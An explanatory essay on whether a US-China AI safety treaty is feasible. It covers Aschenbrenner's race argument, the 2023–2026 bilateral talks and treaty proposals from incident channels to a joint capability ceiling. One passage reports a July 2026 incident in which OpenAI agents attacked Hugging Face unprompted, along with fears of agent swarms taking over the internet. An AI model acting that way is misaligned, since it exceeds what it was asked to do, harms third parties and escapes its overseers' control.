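# Is an international AI safety treaty feasible, and would China negotiate only after giving up hope of AI dominance?

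## The treaty question and the state of US-China talks

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that China would negotiate only once its leaders knew they could not win the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work.

An AI safety treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or supervises the development or use of AI in order to prevent catastrophic harm. Its advocates worry about AI-designed pathogens, attacks on banks or power grids, a war that starts because a machine misread a radar screen, and AI systems that nobody can switch off. No such treaty exists, and whether one could exist depends heavily on its terms. Promising to telephone the other capital after an accident would require almost no sacrifice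 from a government, while halting the training of new models would require both governments to give up what they are competing for. A person can consistently think the phone call is easy and the halt hopeless, and some of the disagreement over Aschenbrenner's claim probably comes from people who have different treaties in mind.

Most of the argument concerns the United States and China. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at any given time, needs enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by the research institute Epoch AI found about three quarters of their combined performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only part of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no third country came close. An agreement between Washington and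 Beijing would therefore cover most of the compute available for frontier AI. If either stayed out, a leading developer would be free to carry on.

Other governments matter in narrower ways. Companies in Taiwan make the chips, and companies in the Netherlands make the machines that print them. Some safeguards work only if they are worldwide. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of physical security at biological laboratories. He still thought that the United States and China would have to lay the foundation.

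### Treaties, executive agreements and promises

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. American law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that the president makes under the Constitution with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes when all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, six more than the 65 it needed. The treaty banning nuclear tests failed in 1999 with only 48 votes in favor.

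Presidents can avoid this by using an executive agreement, which binds the United States in international law just as a treaty does. The president can conclude one either on his own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 by signing a memorandum that never went to the Senate for a vote, and an AI hotline could be set up the same way.

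A limit on AI development would be harder to put in place. A 1961 federal statute forbids the government to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with the authority of Congress, and nobody has tested whether a cap on training AI models would count as such a limit. A more practical obstacle is that private companies build America's frontier AI, so a president who promised Beijing to restrain them would need the legal power to do it. That power would probably require an act of Congress, whatever form the international agreement took.

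The weakest form is the political commitment, a public promise between governments that is not legally binding, such as a joint statement by two presidents. Its terms can still be demanding. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment on the American side, yet it set numerical limits on uranium enrichment and provided for inspections. But because the commitment was only political, Donald Trump could withdraw from the deal in 2018 without asking anyone's consent.

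Ratification is mostly a problem on the American side. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification, and the Communist Party controls the committee, so a treaty that Xi Jinping wanted would be unlikely to fail there.

One international agreement on AI that its drafters meant to be binding already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, under Joe Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain and the European Union. A signatory becomes a party only by ratifying the convention, which takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have done so. By the middle of 2025 too few had ratified it. China took no part in the drafting and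 could join only by invitation, after the convention is in force.

Even if every signatory became a party, the convention would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. It requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which suits problems such as a welfare agency's software wrongly rejecting applicants. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also mostly excludes research on unreleased systems. A treaty on catastrophic risk would have to start with these excluded cases, such as military targeting systems and unreleased models in laboratories.

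### The talks from Geneva to Washington

The official US-China talks on AI date back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and affirmed that experts from the two governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from five ministries and agencies and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

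The two sides announced no agreement. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", a phrase that usually signals polite disagreement in diplomacy. Washington complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, said the conversation drifted towards politics and trade because the Americans had brought technical experts while the Chinese had brought political and foreign policy officials. Singer gave much the same account, adding that in his view the Chinese delegates had come to get the US to lift its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai is more positive, describing "in-depth discussions" of risks and global governance, but it also reports no result.

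Six months later, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment that covers a single decision, one that neither military was known to be handing over to a machine. It is still the best-documented item in this chronology, because each government included the promise in its own published account of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

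Biden left office without a second round of expert talks, and AI did not return to the presidential level until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side was vaguer. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced a dialogue, though Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it to the press. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened by emphasizing stability and confidence for businesses. The visit also produced a Board of Trade with a remit of "non-sensitive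 goods", which analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) interpreted as a way to exclude AI and advanced chips from its discussions.

AI then returned to the agenda through the trade talks. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries' economic negotiators discussed it during their regular consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent pressed for a channel through which each government could warn the other of serious AI incidents. It is a little worrying that a finance minister ran these talks, since the Geneva discussion seems to have failed because the wrong people were in the room. Brookings warned that the same mismatch could happen again.

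The Washington summit produced the most concrete results so far. In a fact sheet released on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines that surpass humanity. This time the Chinese government confirmed the substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed to both governments the incident channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications.

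The two governments' accounts still differ slightly. Washington reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Beijing's statement, as Reuters reported it, kept calling the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. This difference is fairly harmless, but the lack of a definition of an "incident" is more serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would then have to tell the other. Without a definition, whoever has the bad news can decide whether it counts as an incident. An American laboratory whose model breaks into a foreign company's servers, for example, could treat the break-in as an embarrassment and keep it quiet.

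The administration also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

By November the two countries were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said they "are establishing" it in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations before he left for China. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Shortly afterwards, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the arrangement even more cautiously, as an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, which is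 less than the White House had announced in September.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting that year. Afterwards, the American side made two claims about AI.

The AI "guardrails" Trump has described are, at this stage, an intention to agree on something. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, and admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that they were going to do "some joint guardrails". Trump's own remarks are the only primary source for either phrase. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers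 few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The second claim, from Bessent, is more substantive. In a television interview on 20 November, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved whenever their armed forces use AI to make decisions. He was inconsistent about the scope, applying the rule at one point to "any military decisions that SI makes" and at another only to a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version of the understanding, but might not break the second if a general had ordered the offensive.

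China's account was less detailed. Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI so that the technology always stays under human control. His appeal is compatible with what Bessent described, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't confirm a military agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would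 work or who would monitor it.

The reported Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is far weaker. Its wording is also weaker. In Lima the presidents affirmed human *control* over one decision, while in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, they agreed on human *involvement* in many. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but might have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation unless the two sides spell out which decisions must stay in human hands.

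None of the results since 2024 legally binds either country. The Lima sentence and the September announcements are political commitments, and the Shenzhen understanding is an oral one that only one participant has described in any detail. None of them limits AI development either. Both governments can still train any model they like, on as many chips as they can get, and release it untested. The Lima and Shenzhen promises restrict how armed forces may use AI, and the incident channel would restrict nothing. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing comes closest to limiting development, but the two countries would only compare methods and would not be required to test.

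Chinese officials joined talks several times while their country was still competing hard, and in May 2026 they were more willing than the White House to announce that they had. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim if it is taken to mean that Beijing would refuse to talk until it had lost. But his claim was about a treaty, and nothing in these talks resembled one. Neither China nor the United States has yet been asked in them to give up anything that would slow it down.

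The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies, which Trump will host at his Doral golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. New technologies are among the main themes, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian weekly AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A multilateral agreement on AI looks unlikely there. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cited sources in July who said the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda. Washington has since asked the group not to govern AI. Anything new would more likely come from Trump and Xi's own meeting. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times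 that all these summits should be judged by whether their agreements turn into working arrangements. For AI, the two governments could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident.

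## The argument that China will bargain only once it cannot win

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty takes up only a few paragraphs of *Situational Awareness*. They come near the end of a chapter in which he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does, and he treats a safety treaty as something other people hope for. He didn't number his premises, but there seem to be six:

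1. A government that takes the dangers of AI seriously will also see that its economic and military position depends on AI.
2. A lead of only a few months could be decisive.
3. In a close race, both sides would therefore have a strong reason to break an agreement, which makes any agreement unstable.
4. A lead of about two years would give the leading country enough time to make its AI safe.
5. Once the United States is clearly going to win, China will know that its only option is to negotiate.
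6. The United States can then offer to leave China's government alone and to share the benefits of AI. In return, China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

### Why he expects a treaty to fail in a close race

Aschenbrenner expects leaders to become more competitive once they understand how dangerous AI is, whereas advocates of a treaty often hope that this understanding will lead them to cooperate. He reasons that a president who believes AI could wipe out humanity must also believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and will not want a rival to have it first. He also points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks deal with a much easier problem.

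He illustrates how much a lead matters with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition led by the United States destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 292 people, while by his figures the Iraqis lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He then supposes that superintelligent AI systems produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks nuclear weapons would not save the losing side, because the winner could find the loser's submarines and missile launchers and shoot down whatever was left.

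A lead of months would be enough only if there were also an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability once AI systems do most AI research. Aschenbrenner calls it plausible, rather than likely, that such a lead would then be decisive. Much of his case against a treaty depends on this claim.

If months are decisive, then breakout (leaving or secretly breaking an agreement to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond) becomes very tempting. In a footnote, he explains why nuclear arms control survived the same temptation. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially from the 1980s, but each kept thousands of warheads. If either had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, a country that secretly built fifty could have dictated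 terms, because no one else would have had any.

Aschenbrenner argues that an arms agreement is stable when it leaves both sides with so many weapons that cheating hardly matters, and unstable when it leaves them with almost none or when technology is changing fast. His example of an unstable agreement is the naval limits agreed after the First World War. He expects AI limits to be unstable for the same reasons. But the argument in his footnote doesn't apply to every agreement about AI. For instance, neither government could gain much by breaking a promise to report accidents.

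A longer lead helps with safety because the leading country can give up part of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines that the United States might need to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its own systems. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably skip the delay.

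He would offer China a deal when an American victory was clear but not yet complete. The United States would also have reason to bargain then, to avoid a standoff or a last-minute Chinese attack on its AI programme. He takes the terms from the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. He calls this the only approach with a record of success.

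### Before a clear lead and after one

A common summary of this argument is that China will negotiate only when it has lost hope of winning. This conflates the claim that no good treaty is possible before the United States has a clear lead with the claim that China will agree to a deal afterwards.

If China will bargain only once it cannot win, an American lead is necessary for a deal but not necessarily sufficient. Aschenbrenner treats it as sufficient when he writes that Chinese leaders will "know their only option is to come to the table". A person could accept that a treaty is hopeless during a close race and still expect China to refuse one, or to attack, after losing.

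Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out a treaty before there is a clear lead. He writes that the odds of a good enough one seem slim, at least in the early phase around superintelligence. His reasons apply to both countries, although the common summary of his argument places the whole obstacle in Beijing. An American president who thought a few months could decide everything would be as tempted to cheat as Xi, and Chinese negotiators would know it. So on Aschenbrenner's premises, China could be willing to sign a treaty during a close race and the treaty would still fail.

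A disaster might also produce a deal while both countries were still in the race. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI risk company Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira so in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Jeremie Harris described an AI incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which he would expect Trump to deal directly with Xi. This forecast is a guess, and it only partly helps the case for a treaty. Harris considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also thinks nobody currently has the technology to confirm that China has stopped, so Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout remains.

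The claim about what happens once the US has a clear lead is much weaker. Aschenbrenner himself expects that a country about to lose will be tempted to attack its rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead becomes permanent, and he gives this as a reason to offer the deal. But a desperate Chinese government with nuclear weapons might choose to attack rather than negotiate.

Timing is also a problem, because Chinese leaders have to believe that they have lost while they can still cause enough trouble for the United States to prefer a deal. If the offer comes too early, they will still hope to catch up, particularly if they think they can steal a finished American model. Aschenbrenner warns in the same chapter that they could. If the offer comes too late, the United States can impose its terms. The time between the two might be short, especially if AI is improving as quickly as he expects.

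Beijing would also have to trust the promise of non-interference, and it is hard to see what would make the United States keep its word once it could disarm China at will. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked people who want the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage how they thought China would react. Aschenbrenner expects China to give in, but he offers very little evidence beyond the nuclear precedent.

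### Chips for Peace and the entente

Like Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe had worked at OpenAI and wanted democracies to lead first and bargain later. His *Chips for Peace* (2024), published a month after Aschenbrenner's essays and named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposed an alliance built on control of AI chips. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and working together to keep high-risk AI from countries outside the agreement.

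The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, by O'Keefe's account, so they could deny chips to countries that refused to join a treaty or broke its rules. This pressure differs from the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind, because a government could join as the easiest way to get chips while still hoping for AI dominance.

O'Keefe left open whether China could become a member, but noted that the scheme would be seriously weaker without China if the country succeeded in building its own chip industry. He therefore thinks a strong China would be a more valuable member, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks a strong China makes an agreement unstable. O'Keefe also warned that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models shared with it. China could do the same with the benefits Aschenbrenner wants to offer it.

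Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to Aschenbrenner's position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by developing it quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, winning over more and more countries until its remaining adversaries were better off taking the same bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the strategy, said that it was gaining support among American and allied national security officials, and that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same name for it.

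In both plans China bargains last and from weakness, but the terms differ. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese government alone, whereas Amodei wanted countries to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy in return for the benefits. It is hard to imagine the Communist Party joining a coalition that promotes democracy, however far behind China's AI companies had fallen, so Aschenbrenner's offer seems much more realistic on this point.

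### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei kept to this view for more than a year after *Machines of Loving Grace*. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he wrote that a temporary American lead might turn into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He added that both countries would rationally keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. In January 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies and to keep advanced chips from China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

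By September 2026 Amodei seems to have decided that the evidence now existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

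Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, which Anthropic promised to accept without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that these steps don't have to happen strictly in order, and that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

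According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he described four levels of cooperation with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves in between. He modeled the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Both governments still hoped to prevail during those talks, so SALT is a very different model from an entente that isolates its adversaries until they give in.

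But Amodei still wanted the United States to keep its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, guard models against theft, and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). He also acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Anthropic made a similar case in its scenarios for 2028, where it urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

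So Amodei changed his mind about slowing down and about whether to seek an agreement with China before winning. His new reason is a danger that threatens both countries. Aschenbrenner might reply that Amodei is following his advice to build a lead and then give up some of it to work on safety. That is true of the slowdown at home, but not of the talks with Beijing, which Aschenbrenner would put off until China had clearly lost.

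### Whether the argument helps to create the race

Chinese state media took Amodei's essay as hostile rather than conciliatory. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily accused American companies of trying to hinder China's progress, in an article quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily also said that the United States and China should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

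Critics of Aschenbrenner had already warned in 2024 that predicting a race with China could help cause one. If influential Americans say that China will dominate the world unless the United States gets to superintelligence first, Chinese leaders have a good reason to start racing. These critics drew on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied ten dangers to humanity, from nuclear proliferation to the hole in the ozone layer, in his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when they treated a danger mainly as a matter of national security, and did better when they treated it as a threat to everyone. After the Second World War, for example, they considered placing atomic energy under international control, but each cared more about not losing the arms race.

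The critics think Aschenbrenner is encouraging the same mistake, since in his account the danger is largely that China gets the technology. They also doubt that the United States would slow down after pulling ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A government that has spent years believing that second place means ruin will probably struggle to accept that its lead is large enough to slow down.

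The best reply to Sears is that the cases differ in more than how governments talked about them. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer at a bearable cost, and those gases offered no military advantage, whereas atomic bombs did. Governments may have treated the bomb as a matter of national security because it was one, in which case describing it differently would not have saved the plan for international control. It is hard to separate the two explanations with only ten cases. AI also has so much commercial and military value that China and the United States would almost certainly compete over it even without Aschenbrenner's writing.

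This reply answers the charge that the argument creates the race better than it answers the charge that the argument makes the race worse. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cited a study which found that describing adversaries in negative terms makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. Falcucci admitted that the study did not cover political leaders, so it is weak evidence about Trump or Xi. But a president who wanted a deal would have to persuade a public that had spent years hearing that China must not win. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the race, it would probably be wise to publicize his argument a little less.

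### How the assumptions look in late 2026

Washington has come to see predominance in AI as the prize. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September, and Bessent said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Fear of AI itself has not grown as much, at least in the White House. Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called such fears a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. Aschenbrenner expected governments to recognize the danger and the prize together, and to compete despite the danger. Trump seems to want the prize without believing in much of the danger, which gives him little reason to seek a treaty. He might behave quite differently if he changed his mind about the risk.

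Aschenbrenner's warning that China could catch up looks sound. In 2024 he judged Chinese models to be, at best, on par with those of second-tier American laboratories and called many of them copies, but he expected China to become a formidable competitor. By September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, many users were moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

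The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted has not appeared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. Chinese companies stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American laboratories have already proven, and picking up ideas from published research and from spies. Without any of this, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, so even if the United States could stop all of it, the American lead would still be ten or eleven months short of two years. These estimates are rough, but they fall well short of Aschenbrenner's target. Chip restrictions are unlikely to make up the difference, because on their own they will largely fail to slow China down, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

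The United States is not clearly winning, so nobody can yet say whether China would bargain if it were clearly losing. The Trump administration also has not offered anything like Aschenbrenner's deal. The 2026 talks took place with the two countries close to parity, but they didn't test whether a binding limit is possible in a close race.

Aschenbrenner also assumed that an American government with a lead would be willing to give up some of it for safety. Trump has shown no sign of such willingness. He answered calls for a slowdown by saying he wanted to keep the lead. Because that lead is only six or seven months, a half-year delay might appear to use up nearly all of it.

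However, Chinese companies learn from American models, so delaying the release of those models would slow Chinese companies too. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the American lead might barely change. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones. Limits on development itself, such as a cap on the compute used for research, would shrink the lead more. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a good part of the lead but not all of it, and concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

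## What a treaty could require, from an incident hotline to a halt

Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty without describing it in much detail. Other people have written proposals for what the United States and China should agree to, ranging from reporting accidents to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The proposals differ in what the governments must do, who else has to join, when the obligations begin, what happens if a country cheats, and what China gets out of it.

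### Reporting accidents and comparing tests

The least demanding proposal is for each government to tell the other when an AI system does serious harm or gets out of control. Washington and Beijing announced a channel for this in September 2026 but haven't defined what counts as an incident. They could model a definition on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and which both countries have joined. It requires a country to report an accident if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger people on the other side. The convention is binding but doesn't limit how many reactors a country builds. An AI agreement could have a similar trigger, such as a model breaking into computers in another country.

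Some of the groundwork exists. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019, and the two institutions have published reports on AI terminology.

Enforcement would be weak, because if one government hid an accident, the other could do little except complain and stop reporting its own. But a government would gain little by hiding one. China would receive warnings as well as give them, which could be valuable if the next accident starts in an American laboratory.

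The two governments could also compare how they test AI models before release. Singer wanted them to start with tests for the most extreme risks. Unlike car crash tests, AI tests in both countries are mostly unstandardised, and a model's known abilities can change after release when its developer updates it or users discover new ones. He also suggested discussing how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He thought both sides were readier for this than in 2024, partly because the Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's.

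Singer thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. This limit might be hard to keep, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a bioweapon is partly a set of instructions. The exchange would probably have to stay fairly general, which would make it safer but less useful.

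### Joint work against criminals and terrorists

A more ambitious proposal is for the two governments to work together against people who would use AI to harm both countries. Singer argued that neither could contain this danger alone, because people anywhere can misuse a model, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. He rejected trading advanced chips for safety promises, and thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable.

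Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has drawn up the most detailed plan of this kind. His Strategic AI Dialogue would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bessent would lead the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, and both would attend at least two meetings a year. Bishop hopes that having senior leaders involved would keep the talks from getting stuck in a bureaucracy that can't decide anything. The agenda would include nuclear command, engineered diseases, AI-enabled crime, cyberattacks, financial stability and incident reports.

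Bishop would include China's army and its Ministry of State Security, because civilian regulators can't deal with some of the worst dangers. That makes sense, but the ministry is China's main civilian spy agency, so American officials would have to discuss weaknesses in AI models with people whose colleagues might want to exploit them.

The dialogue has no trigger and no penalties. It would produce shared definitions, joint research and narrow understandings, and the two governments would later try to extend the successful ones to other countries. China would get help with dangers it can't handle alone and a standing meeting of equals, but not the relief from export controls that its officials reportedly wanted in Geneva. Those officials might think the offer gives them too little. Bishop doubted that the politics would allow his plan, which he wrote with OpenAI's model Astra because he thought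 AI should have a say.

Joint work against misuse could become more disruptive for Chinese companies if it led to rules for the models themselves. These companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards. A rule requiring safeguards that users can't remove would therefore threaten the way these companies do business, while sharing intelligence about a gang of fraudsters would not.

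### Limits that begin when danger signs appear

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a conditional treaty. Trump and Xi would promise that nobody in their countries would develop unsafe AI, but the promise would restrict companies only when their models came too close to being able to cause a global catastrophe.

A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, would decide whether a model was safe. Such a network already existed, but China would have to be admitted. Governments would make companies cooperate by controlling their access to computing power. The article proposed offering China control of computing power "on equal terms", in place of restrictions that the United States imposes alone. It predicted that other countries would follow once the United States and China had signed.

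Under this plan, people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can sign the same treaty. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away would expect the treaty to impose no burden until then, and someone who expects it within three years would have rules ready in time. Neither government has to regulate first and risk giving the other an advantage.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that strict limits should start early because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. If tests miss that point, a dangerous model will already exist, and governments will have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

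Even if the tests worked, the country whose company was closest to the danger line would have the most to gain from calling the results inconclusive, just when the treaty first became binding. Institutes could embarrass that country, and controls on compute would already be in place. That is better than starting from nothing, but a conditional treaty seems to postpone Aschenbrenner's problem more than it solves it.

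### Plan A and a shared speed limit

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a fictional timeline by the AI Futures Project, describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it predicts they will do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, as did Aschenbrenner.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the deal. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation after several alarming advances in AI in the late 2020s, and China accepts. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only below a capability ceiling that both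 countries raise together, at the same rate.

Under Plan A, the two countries stop raising AI capability in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They then use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want. Plan A also avoids moving too slowly, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The contributor cites the Iran nuclear deal and concludes that the two countries should get what they need from the plan within a decade or two.

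An 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a treaty with no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what it was doing. Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would be treated separately. Every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join, and in return would receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

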